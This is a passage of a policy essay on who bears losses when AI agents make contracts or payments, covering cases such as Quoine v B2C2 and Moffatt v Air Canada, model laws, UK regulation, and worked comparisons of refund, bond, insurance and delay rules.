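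One of the Act's two rules about errors lets an individual undo an order if she made a mistake while dealing with another party's program, such as typing an extra zero on a website, and the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return the goods as reasonably instructed, and not have benefited from them. The rule covers a person's own mistakes, so it probably doesn't help if her AI agent added the zero.

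The other rule applies if the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows it, that party can undo an order containing an error that the other would have caught by following the procedure. This is a form of duty-based liability in which the parties choose the duty themselves.

### Quoine v B2C2

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and used its own software to place many of the exchange's orders. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update that software, which stopped placing orders. Six days later, few orders were left. The exchange's systems wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, as possibly unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

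That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software offered ether at 10 bitcoin whenever it had too little market data to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges rejected Quoine's argument that the trades were void for mistake and held that it had broken its contract by cancelling them. One party's mistake does not normally undo a contract, because the other party needs to be able to rely on what it was told. The exception is when the other party knew about the mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, sellers offered hare skins at a price per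 pound when they meant a price per piece. The buyer could not enforce the offer, because he could not reasonably have believed that the sellers meant it.

At common law, the other party must actually know about the mistake, although deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. Courts in Singapore can also set aside a contract if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. English courts probably cannot do this.

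Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so the majority looked at what its programmer had known from when he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He had set the 10-bitcoin price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions, and had thought it unlikely that anyone would pay it.

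The majority also held that the customers' mistake could not make a contract void, because it did not concern one of the contract's terms, such as the price. The exchange's software had bought for the customers at the best available price, as designed, and their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly.

If the manager asked for 100 lamps and the agent wrote 1,000 in the order, the mistake concerns a term of the contract, the quantity. If he instead told the agent to keep the shelves stocked, and it ordered 1,000 after misreading a stock list, the shop's mistake is about its own stock. That order would probably stand even if the wholesaler knew about the mistake.

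The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. B2C2's own programmer thought the next morning that something had gone wrong, and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and thought B2C2 should give up its windfall.

The majority's decision put the loss on the company best placed to prevent it. Quoine controlled the passwords and could have limited the price at which its exchange bought for customers. An alert that might have revealed the fault was switched off. But a test based on a programmer's knowledge gives a trader little reason to make its software look for other people's errors. British banks in the cash machine disputes likewise had little reason to investigate complaints that they could dismiss.

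The majority also tied its reasoning to deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input. The AI models behind today's agents often don't, and no programmer decided in advance how a wholesaler's AI agent should respond to an order for 1,000 lamps. A court might instead look at what the wholesaler's staff knew, or at a log in which the agent marked the order as unusual. The judgment does not settle whether such a log would count as the wholesaler's knowledge.

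### Moffatt v Air Canada

Companies also use automated systems to talk to customers before a sale. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused him the reduced fare and offered him a C$200 coupon.

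In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied liability for what its chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

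Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. He won because of negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had not taken reasonable care to give accurate information. The case therefore does not prove that a chatbot can make a contract, although people sometimes cite it as proof. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. A small claims decision does not bind other courts, but few of them are likely to accept the airline's argument.

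The incentive is sensible because the airline can fix its chatbot once for all customers. But a passenger who loses a few hundred dollars must be persistent to recover the money. Moffatt spent months emailing the airline before he brought his claim. If most customers give up, the company pays for only a small part of the harm its chatbot causes.

### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for national legislatures and has no force until a country enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer model law meant to make enactment easier for Commonwealth countries.

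Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding which person, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The official guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the lamp order, all three factors point to the shop, although the agent provider may control some of the settings.

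Article 8 softens this rule, but countries can leave it out. It prevents a party from relying on the other side's automated action if two conditions are met:

- the other side could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the other side did not expect it.

This would help the shop more than the majority's approach in Quoine. It covers any unexpected action, so the shop could rely on it even if its agent had misread the stock list. The wholesaler's actual knowledge doesn't matter if it should have realised that something was wrong. The guide also includes interference by third parties, which would seem to cover prompt injection. A user might still struggle to show that an agent's error was unexpected if the provider had warned that its agents make errors.

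While drafting the model law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine what a party knows when software acts for it. It left the matter to judges, so the problem of the wholesaler's log remains. The model law also does not deal with the agent provider, so if Article 7 makes the shop responsible to the wholesaler, the shop has to rely on other law to recover anything from the provider.

Businesses can write their own rules instead. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for this purpose, prepared for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved it.

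### The Law Commission and English law

Some English lawyers doubt that two AI agents can make a binding contract at all. Browne Jacobson's *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* points out that agreement is difficult to identify if nobody has read the terms. But the Singapore judges relied on a 2007 English decision about software that issued insurance policies automatically. The English court held the insurers to policies they did not yet know existed, because by choosing to sell through the software they had agreed in advance to what it issued within their limits. A court would probably treat most AI agents the same way, at least when they stay within their instructions.

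The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, has not proposed a rule for these contracts. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) raises the "potentially radical" option of giving AI systems legal personality, but says that current systems may not be advanced enough to justify it. An AI agent with legal personality could in theory owe the wholesaler money, but that would be useful only if the agent had money or insurance. Otherwise, its user and provider could leave the debt with an agent that couldn't pay it, and they would have less reason to check its orders.

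The discussion paper also warns that sometimes "no natural or legal person" will be liable for harm that an AI system causes, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. This gap is less likely to arise with contracts, because the ordinary rule makes the user responsible. The greater danger with contracts is that the user bears losses that only the provider could have prevented.

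The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes projects on product liability and automated decisions by public bodies, but none on contracts made by AI. Its latest work on AI is *Product liability*, a consultation that runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The proposals would extend producers' strict liability to software and AI systems. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not compensate a shop for 900 unwanted lamps.

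The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in July 2026 that contract, negligence and other established rules can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). This suggests that courts can resolve such cases, but it is less informative about whether their rulings would give anyone a reason to add a check.

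### An order for 1,000 lamps instead of 100

As a simple check, somebody could ask the shop's manager to confirm any order at least five times the usual size. This would take a minute and rarely bother anyone. The following invented figures show who would gain from adding this check.

If the order stands, the shop sells the 900 extra lamps for £16 each and loses £3,600, while the wholesaler makes £3 on each, or £2,700. If the shop can cancel, the wholesaler pays £900 to collect the lamps and makes no profit on them. Either way, the two businesses together lose £900, so the check is worthwhile.

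Under strict attribution, the order binds the shop whatever the wholesaler knew. The check would save the shop from a £3,600 loss. The wholesaler would give up £2,700 by asking the shop about the order, so it would ask only if it hoped to keep the shop as a customer. The agent provider pays nothing in either case. It benefits from offering the check only if customers choose agents that have it, and few customers can compare how often different agents make mistakes.

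A mistake rule lets the shop cancel if the wholesaler knew, or in some versions should have known, that the order was wrong. A wholesaler that stays silent earns £2,700 if it wins the dispute and loses £900 if it doesn't, so staying silent is profitable unless it expects to lose more than three quarters of such disputes. If only actual knowledge counts, an automated wholesaler will seldom lose. It also has a reason not to install software that flags strange orders, because a flag could become evidence of knowledge. A rule based on what the wholesaler should have known gives it more reason to query strange orders. The shop still gains from checking, but less than under strict attribution, because it wins some disputes.

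Suppose the law instead gave businesses and their AI agents the right to correct errors that American law gives individuals. The shop could then cancel unless the wholesaler had given it a chance to correct the order. The wholesaler would gain from asking the shop to confirm the order, since it would otherwise pay £900 to collect the lamps. The shop would have less reason to check the order itself, because it could usually send the lamps back.

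| Rule | Shop | Wholesaler | Agent provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict attribution | Gains, by avoiding a £3,600 loss | Loses £2,700 of profit | No direct gain |
| Mistake rule | Gains, but less | Gains only if it expects to lose over three quarters of disputes | No direct gain |
| Right to correct errors | Gains little | Gains, by avoiding £900 of return costs | No direct gain |

The effect of a right to correct errors depends on who answers the confirmation request. If the request goes to the shop's agent, which has already misread the instruction, the agent may confirm 1,000. The wholesaler has then offered a chance to correct the error, so the shop loses its right to cancel and the wholesaler keeps its £2,700. The wholesaler would therefore gain more from a confirmation step that fails to catch errors than from one that works, as with some of the warnings that banks showed under Britain's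 voluntary code.

In Britain, the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002 require online sellers to let customers identify and correct input errors before they order. A customer who was not given this chance can generally cancel. But businesses can agree to drop the requirement, and it is unclear whether an AI agent's misreading counts as an input error.

### Agent providers' disclaimers

The provider would gain from a confirmation step if it had to pay for its agent's mistakes, but its contract with the user often protects it from that cost. Under typical terms, the provider supplies the software "as is", the user is responsible for checking what it does, and the provider's liability is capped at the fees paid over the past year. If the shop pays £20 a month, the cap is £240, less than 7% of its £3,600 loss.

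Pinsent Masons reports that the Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks warranties, indemnities and exclusions typically determine whether a loss can be passed up the supply chain. It is difficult to claim in negligence for purely financial loss without a special relationship, which usually involves a contract. A shop whose only contract is with the agent provider therefore has little prospect of suing the developer of the underlying AI model. The taskforce largely kept its position in its final statement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

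In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally requires an exclusion of liability in one business's standard terms with another to be reasonable. A court might accept a low cap on liability for a cheap product, particularly if the shop could have set a limit on quantities.

The Consumer Rights Act 2015 gives consumers stronger protection. A provider cannot exclude its duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill, and an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The consumer still has to show that the provider breached that duty. One wrong order may not prove a breach if even a carefully built agent makes occasional mistakes.

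In March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company supplied it. A retailer therefore cannot blame its chatbot's supplier when the chatbot misleads a customer, though it may be able to recover the cost from that supplier. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The threat of a fine doesn't depend on customers bringing claims, so it could make up for some of the claims that customers give up on.

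The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes a company whose agent manages a customer's shopping and household bills. It suggests safeguards including mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions and "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". These safeguards are illustrations and create no new legal duties, and the paper does not define a high-risk action. They also would not cover an agent that followed a vague instruction badly. Still, a provider could be at risk of misleading consumers if it advertises an agent as safe to leave alone while its small print makes the customer responsible for every error.

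Consumers can often get out of a purchase without disputing whether their agent's contract binds them. Under the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013, they can cancel most online purchases of goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. A consumer whose agent bought too many lamps could send them back. Because returns are expensive, retailers have a reason to question odd orders. The right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, where an agent's mistake can be costly.

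The shop has no such right, because it bought the lamps for its business. Consumer contract law, unlike the scam refund rules, does not protect very small businesses.

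## Liability rules that could keep checks on AI agents

A confirmation step could have stopped both the order for 1,000 lamps and the payment of the false £900 invoice. The agent provider was well placed to add one, but would usually owe nothing for leaving it out. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget and books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user, the agent provider, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options or the payment firm could bear the loss, and no rule decides which. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who also founded an AI company, would assign liability in advance to whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply. This is difficult because several companies can each prevent part of it.

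### One check and several parties

In the earlier model, one firm decided whether to check. Now suppose that an agent provider, a sending firm and a receiving firm might all bear part of a loss. The provider can ask the user to confirm a £1,000 payment to a new payee. In this invented example, one such payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and asking stops 60% of the frauds, so it prevents an average loss of 60p per payment.

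| Effect of the check, per payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss avoided | 60p |
| Provider's cost of running the check | 5p |
| Provider's lost profit when impatient customers give up | 20p |
| Customers' time | 5p |

The check costs society 30p and prevents 60p of losses, so it is worth having. The provider pays 25p of that cost, so it gains from the check only if it bears more than 25/60, or about 42%, of all losses. It would keep the check if it bore half of them, because the check would save it 30p, but would drop it if it bore a third, because the saving would be only 20p. Shares of a loss add up to 100%, so at most two companies can each bear more than 42%.

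The three companies could solve this by bargaining. If the three split losses equally, the provider's check saves the two payment firms 20p each, so they could each pay the provider 3p and all three would gain. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests financial institutions consider sharing risk by contract with agent developers while the rules are uncertain. That could work between a large bank and a few well-known providers, but it can't if the agent logs in with the customer's password and the bank doesn't know an agent is there.

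Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose that 15p of the 20p in lost profit goes to rival providers that skip the check. Society loses nothing when a customer changes provider, so the check costs society 15p, but it costs a provider 25p if its rivals don't check. If the law requires every provider to ask the question, customers cannot avoid it by switching. The provider's cost then falls to 10p and its break-even share to 17%, so a one-third share is enough to make the check worthwhile.

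A voluntary agreement between providers would be unstable because a provider could gain by breaking it. It would save the 5p running cost, keep 5p of its own sales and take 15p from its rivals, a total of 25p, while bearing only 20p more in fraud.

If the law required a check but the provider bore none of the loss, the provider would do the minimum to comply, perhaps by showing a question that users can dismiss without reading. Requiring the check protects careful firms from faster rivals, and making providers bear part of the loss gives them a reason to make the check work.

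Commissions from merchants would raise the share of losses that the provider must bear for the check to be worth keeping. If commissions increased the provider's profit on lost sales from 20p to 30p, the check would cost the provider 35p, and even bearing half the losses would not be enough. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases made through ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026, but Wagman warns that business models change. She proposes that providers owe users a duty of loyalty, similar to the duties of financial advisers.

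Five questions help to compare the possible rules. Does the rule reward checking by the party able to do it? Does it keep checks in place when firms compete on speed? Does it work if the agent provider cannot pay? Does it avoid shifting losses to payments it doesn't cover? Does it avoid stopping too many genuine payments?

### Leaving the loss with the user

Andrew Bailey has suggested that an agent is a tool, which would make its user fully liable. Many providers' terms have a similar effect. Full liability gives users a reason to make the checks that only they can make, such as listing their suppliers or adding the instruction Wagman recommends, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

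If providers of AI agents bear no share of payment losses, they have no financial reason to check payments. A provider would stop asking customers for confirmation even if asking cost only 1p. Customers would put little pressure on it to keep asking, because they can tell which agent is faster more easily than which is more careful.

Users might respond by trusting agents with less. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, argue that people who cannot cap their possible loss will probably delegate only low-stakes tasks. That reduces losses, but users also lose much of the benefit of having an agent.

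The user should still pay for some losses. The family in Wagman's example also got a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and if they never mentioned the beach, nobody else could easily have prevented their disappointment. That reasoning doesn't apply to the flights if the family gave the correct dates.

### Full refunds from the bank

The simplest way to protect users would be to extend Britain's scam refund rules. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* says they will probably need to cover agents that fraudsters manipulate through prompt injection or deceptive product listings.

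If a bank could run the check in the example on the same terms and were fully liable for losses, the check would save it 60p and cost it 25p, so competition would not push the bank to drop it. The victim would get her money back even if the agent provider had gone bankrupt. British reviewers have found little sign that refunds make customers careless.

But the bank can't see the invoice that misled the agent. The agent's provider can see it but would pay nothing. A bank in this position might refuse payments by agents altogether. If it earns 20p on each one and expects to refund 30p, it loses 10p a payment. If the provider could cut the expected refund to 10p by spending 5p a payment, the payments would be worth making, but the provider has no reason to spend the money.

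American banks are already restricting AI agents' access to customers' accounts, and their concerns include payment liability, security and unauthorised transactions, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026). American law doesn't clearly make banks pay for agents' mistakes, so the mere possibility of having to pay may be enough to make them cautious.

Full liability would also give banks little reason to fix false alarms. Many fraud systems raise an alert when one account makes several payment requests in quick succession, and Freshfields points out that an agent can do this legitimately in seconds. Retail Gazette's *UK retailers raise severe concerns over rising agentic AI shopping risks* quotes Emma Banymandhub, who runs the Payments Association, as saying that fraud systems built around human behaviour are "misfiring on legitimate agent traffic",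 though she doesn't say how many times this has happened.

### Sharing between the bank and the agent provider

About a fifth of the retailers that the Payments Association surveyed wanted several parties to share the cost of a disputed purchase. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by Worldpay, which processes payments for merchants and says it is arguing on their behalf, calls for rules under which "no single party carries undue burden". A New York enforcement attorney went further in November, saying that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026).

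In the example, an equal split between one bank and one agent provider would keep the check in place. But Britain already splits scam refunds between the sending and receiving payment firms, so adding the provider as an equal third party would cut each share to a third, which is too little to sustain the check. If the provider instead paid half and each payment firm a quarter, the provider would keep its check, but a payment firm would drop a check with the same costs and benefits because it would save only 15p.

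Fixed shares are cheap to administer because nobody has to prove fault. A careful provider still benefits somewhat, because it has fewer losses to share. But if the provider cannot pay, its half falls on the bank or the victim.

### Liability for a missed duty

Duty-based liability avoids the problem of dividing 60p among companies. A company that skips its listed check bears the whole loss, so several companies can each have the full 60p at stake, provided the others have done their own checks.

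*Delegation Rights* (2026) sets out what such duties might be for certified agents. The agent provider would be responsible if its agent exceeded the authorised scope, ignored a user's withdrawal of permission or failed to keep the required logs. The company whose service the agent uses would be responsible for negligent security, and for excluding certified agents arbitrarily or refusing them without a logged reason. Few liability proposals penalise a company for blocking legitimate activity. This one would make a bank take into account some of the harm from false alarms, which otherwise falls on its customers.

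Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could also expect retailers to verify an agent's authority before completing a sale. It suggests splitting authorisation into two stages. If an agent has a budget of £100 a month, the first stage concerns whether the user granted that budget, and the second whether each purchase stayed within it. The company that deploys the agent might have to take some responsibility for the second stage.

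British law already has a rule of this kind. A payment firm that omits required strong customer authentication must generally refund the customer, as Oxford Law Blogs (2026) explains. Wagman cites the chip card liability shift as another precedent. Both rules work because a computer record shows whether the check took place. A record can also show whether an agent spent more than £100. It is much harder to decide whether a provider did enough to protect its agent from prompt injection, and any official list of defences would soon be out of date.

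*Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that a higher standard of care for agents built for one field could discourage large developers from making them. A business might then pay its suppliers through a general-purpose assistant, which would be held to a lower standard. Applying the higher standard whenever an agent makes a payment, whatever the product is called, would reduce this risk.

The user still bears the loss if everyone performed their duties and the fraud succeeded anyway.

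### Refunding first and recovering afterwards

The law could instead make the sending firm refund the victim promptly, then let it recover the money from whichever company broke a duty. Britain already does this for unauthorised payments made through payment initiation providers, and the EU plans to allow a similar claim against online platforms. Pinsent Masons suggests the developer could bear primary responsibility if the weakness was in the agent's underlying software. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that there are essential gaps in liability for agents, especially for AI model developers. A bank's right of recovery might partly close these gaps without the victim having to find out whose model her agent used.

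A bank is also better placed to sue than most victims. If one web page misleads 10,000 agents into paying £95 each, hardly any users will sue. A bank that has refunded 2,000 of those users has a claim for £190,000 and can show that the payments follow a pattern.

The provider's effective share of losses depends on how often the bank can prove fault and collect the money. If the bank succeeds in 40% of cases, the check saves the provider 24p, just less than the 25p it costs. At 50%, the check saves 30p, so the provider has reason to keep it. A modest improvement in evidence could therefore determine whether the provider checks.

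Recovery can also become too easy. A bank that recovers 95% of its refunds bears only 3p of the 60p, so it might neglect checks that only it can make. The law could prevent this by refusing recovery to a bank that broke one of its own duties, or by leaving every bank with a fixed part of each loss.

The Payments Association (2026) complains that Britain's refund rules apply only at the last stage of a scam, which often begins with a sponsored advertisement or marketplace listing. Its members would gain if platforms paid more of the losses. But an agent that finds a fake shop through an advertisement has also relied on a platform. A right of recovery could apply to that platform if it had ignored reports about the shop.

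### Insurance and bonds

A right to recover a loss from a company is worthless if the company has no money. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that the people behind an agent may be in another country, dead, unable to pay or difficult to find. It concludes that the law should also be able to hold AI agents accountable. This would help someone recover a lost payment only if the agent had assets.

A provider can lose its reason to check long before it goes bankrupt. Suppose it has assets of £1 million and the main danger is a flaw that would cost £5 million across all its users. The provider can lose at most a fifth of that. Even under full liability, the check that avoids 60p in losses saves the provider only 12p, so it drops the check.

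A bond keeps the provider's own money at risk, because the provider sets the money aside in advance and forfeits it if it owes compensation. Insurance can cover larger losses but may weaken the incentive to take care. In the example, the expected loss on a payment is £1 without the check and 40p with it. If an insurer charged every provider the same premium, it would remove any reason to check. Charging 60p less per payment for agents with a working check would restore that reason.

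Insurance depends on what the insurer can observe. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance risks moral hazard unless liability is also tied to safeguards, such as verifying that the agent keeps to its constraints. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) says insurers also need a method for estimating losses from records of agents' behaviour. Earlier legal and policy proposals largely assumed that such a method existed.

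*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that whoever can observe agents best in real time can both price the risk and reduce it. Its early example of companies selling insured AI labour is an insured voice agent that ElevenLabs, an AI voice company, launched in February 2026. The agent provider will often have the best view. But if a provider owns its insurer, the combined group may run out of money when many claims arrive at once.

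*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Insurers can leave the policyholder with part of each loss, monitor its conduct, require safety measures or refuse cover. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, expects much less benefit for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own customers, because market pressure already encourages some care there. Most mistakes by payment agents are of this kind. He would limit mandatory insurance for advanced AI companies to catastrophic risks and bar the companies from relying purely on insurers they own. A flaw that misleads thousands of agents at once would fall far short of a catastrophe, but it would resemble those risks more than a single wrong hotel booking does.

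Hua and colleagues have designed the Agentic Risk Standard, which separates two kinds of task. If the user risks only the agent's fee, the fee stays in escrow until somebody has verified the work. If the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result, as in currency trading, an underwriter prices the risk, can demand collateral from the provider, and promises to reimburse the user in specified circumstances. Construction companies have long used performance bonds in much the same way.

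In this scheme the user chooses whether to buy the cover. One argument for making it compulsory is that people who don't realise they lack protection are unlikely to buy it. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers might need insurance or a bond before certification. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making the person or company behind an agent fully liable at first, then moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. One idea at the June roundtable that Clifford Chance summarised was to require insurance or deposits only for larger transactions.

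The right size for a bond depends on how much money could be lost before anyone noticed. If a provider limits its agents to £100,000 a day in total payments to new payees, and would detect a fraud within two days, a £200,000 bond covers the worst case. A provider without a total limit would need a far larger bond. Setting bonds this way would reward providers for limiting total payments, a safeguard that individual mandates lack, and a small provider could start with a small bond.

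### A minimum check that nobody may waive

The law could also require a few checks regardless of who bears the loss. For example, when an agent pays a new payee more than £500, the bank could hold the money for four hours and alert the user through a channel that the agent can't read or answer. Because the bank would control the delay, a prompt injection that got the agent to confirm the payment couldn't shorten it.

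The Philadelphia Fed's *AI-enabled fraud is on the rise* notes that faster payment systems have left staff less time to verify requests. A short delay would restore some of that time but do little against fake investments.

If users could waive the delay, providers competing on speed would put a waiver on the set-up screen, and most people would probably accept it. Without a waiver, a business could still avoid delays by confirming its regular suppliers' account numbers in advance, because it would already have done the check.

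The threshold matters a great deal. Suppose agents make 100,000 payments, and a rule delays the 4,000 that are above £500 and go to new payees. Twenty of those are fraudulent, with an average value of £1,200, and the delay lets users stop eight, saving £9,600. If each delay to a genuine payment costs £2, the total cost is £7,960 and the rule is just worthwhile. At £2.50 each, the total would be £9,950, which is more than the rule saves.

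Suppose the other 96,000 payments also include 20 frauds, averaging £60. Delaying those payments as well would save another £480 and cost about £192,000. These invented figures show why a minimum check should be narrow. The result depends heavily on the cost of a delay, which is much harder to measure than a fraud loss.

Fraudsters would ask for £495 to stay below the threshold. The rule could count everything a user sends to a new payee in the first month, but a fraudster with several accounts could still split the money between them.

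### Payments outside the rule

Agents could make displacement much quicker. Participants at the Clifford Chance roundtable described agents choosing between banks, wallets and blockchains from moment to moment. An agent told to pay as quickly as possible might choose a stablecoin only because bank transfers to new payees take four hours, and so avoid the check without anyone intending it to.

*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes x402, a system for automatic payments between machines, as suited to purchases that are "one-shot, instant, irreversible, and small". For other purchases, Coinbase and Shopify have built an escrow system for stablecoins that can hold a payment for a limited time and refund it. The buyer can reclaim the money if the time runs out. Making payments irreversible is therefore a design choice, but a fraudster will not choose escrow unless the rules require it.

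The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation* consultation proposes one set of regulated activities for ordinary money and digital tokens, including stablecoins. This would make it easier to apply the same liability rule to both. But the government is considering covering only stablecoins issued in the UK or a recognised jurisdiction. Agents currently use mostly dollar stablecoins, which could remain outside the rule unless the UK recognises the jurisdiction where they are issued.

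### How the rules compare

| Rule | Rewards the party able to check | Survives competition on speed | Works if the agent provider cannot pay | Avoids displacement | Spares genuine payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User bears the loss | Only the user | No | Yes, but the user gets nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Bank refunds everything | Only the bank | Yes | Yes | No, if banks block agents | Poorly |
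| Bank and provider share | Both, if the shares are large | Sometimes | Only if the bank covers the provider's share | Only if it covers all payment types | Better than full bank liability |
| Duty-based liability | Yes, for listed checks | Yes | Not for the provider's duties | No, fraud moves to unlisted methods | Yes, with well-chosen duties |
| Refund, then recovery | Yes, if fault is provable | Usually | The victim gets a refund, but the provider has less reason to check | Only if it covers all payment types | Depends on the bank's final share |
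| Insurance or bond | Yes, if its price reflects care | Yes, if compulsory | Yes, up to its limit | No, if uncertified agents can still pay | Little direct effect |
| Minimum delay | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, since fraud moves below the threshold | Only with a high threshold |

These rules have different weaknesses, so a combination can work better than any one alone. In the most promising combination, the sending firm refunds the loss promptly, then recovers the money from any provider that broke a clear duty. A bond covers what the provider owes, and large payments to new payees are held for a short time.

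For the false £900 invoice, the delay would give the owner four hours to notice the new account. If she missed the alert, her bank would refund her. If her mandate had fixed the supplier's account number and the agent ignored it, the bank would recover the money from the provider or the bond. If she had told the agent to pay any invoice that looked right, and the provider had met its duties, the sending and receiving firms would split the loss as they do for other scams. Both firms would therefore still have a reason to look for the fraudster's account.

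### Replies from fintech firms and agent providers

The main objection is that checks defeat the purpose of an agent. Pinsent Masons points out that an agent that asks for confirmation of every small action becomes much the same as an ordinary checkout. Wagman says that ChatGPT Wallet still requires approval for each purchase, and that this safeguard will not and should not last. The objection is strong against constant approvals but weaker against a delay that affects 4% of payments, although such a delay could still matter to someone whose agent is trying to book an emergency plumber.

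Philip Belamant, the head of the fintech company Zilch, expects software to manage payments in the background. In the UK government's *UK fintech backed to embrace future payments technology*, he welcomed plans to adapt the rules, which he said should support innovation "while maintaining strong consumer protections". His comment does not specify who should pay for those protections.

Agent providers can also argue that liability would make their products too expensive. Participants at the Clifford Chance event doubted whether consumers would pay enough to cover agents' running costs, and worried that only large platforms would survive. One wanted regulatory relief for new companies with few transactions. But in the earlier example, a fair premium with the check in place is 40p on a £1,000 payment, or 0.04%. That would not ruin a useful service, though real insurers would add their own costs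 and might charge far more while they had little data. Exempting small providers completely would give fraudsters a reason to target their users.

Britain's Financial Services AI Adoption Plan identifies uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption, according to Ashfords. A provider might rather face a known cost that it can insure against than an unknown one that makes banks refuse its agents.

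Banks, by contrast, worry that they will pay for everyone else's mistakes. Participants told the roundtable that if regulators can reach only financial firms, the burden will concentrate on those firms while technology companies remain outside the rules. Freshfields warns that a refund duty like the one for scams could expose payment firms to significant losses because agents can authorise payments so quickly. A right to recover money from providers addresses much of this concern, but only if providers are required to have enough money to pay.

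Some companies would rather leave liability to private standards. Wagman thinks such standards work well for identity and payment technology but poorly for liability, since each company that helps to write them wants someone else to pay. The chip card liability shift is a partial counterexample. Card networks imposed it themselves, which they could do because both card issuers and shops' banks had to follow their rules. A network could make an agent provider pay for losses only if the provider had agreed to the network's rules. Worldpay says no similar shift exists yet for agents, but EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has set up a task force on agent payments.

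### Records of mandates, holds and wrongly stopped payments

PYMNTS reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Without a record of that authorisation, the bank cannot prove that the provider's agent acted outside it. The provider holds much of the evidence and has an incentive to lose it. The law could therefore presume that a provider without a proper log was at fault. A similar presumption in contract disputes would give companies less reason to avoid keeping logs.

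The records should include the user's own words, the limits she approved, any later changes, the information the agent relied on and each confirmation. Wagman wants merchants and payment firms to be able to verify the relevant limits without seeing private instructions. This is sensible because a merchant that knows a customer would pay £200 has less reason to offer £150.

Regulators also need records of the payments that banks delay or refuse. Unlike fraud losses, payments that nervous customers abandon don't lead to claims. A regulator that sees only fraud figures will tend to conclude that more checking is always better.

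False alarms are hard to count because a bank may not know whether an abandoned payment was genuine. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments by agents. Users identify 40 as fraud, 900 go through with no later complaint, and users abandon the other 60. The bank stopped 24 genuine payments for every fraud if all 60 were genuine, but only nine if all 60 were fraudulent. Banks should therefore report abandoned payments separately and ask a sample of those users whether the payments were genuine.

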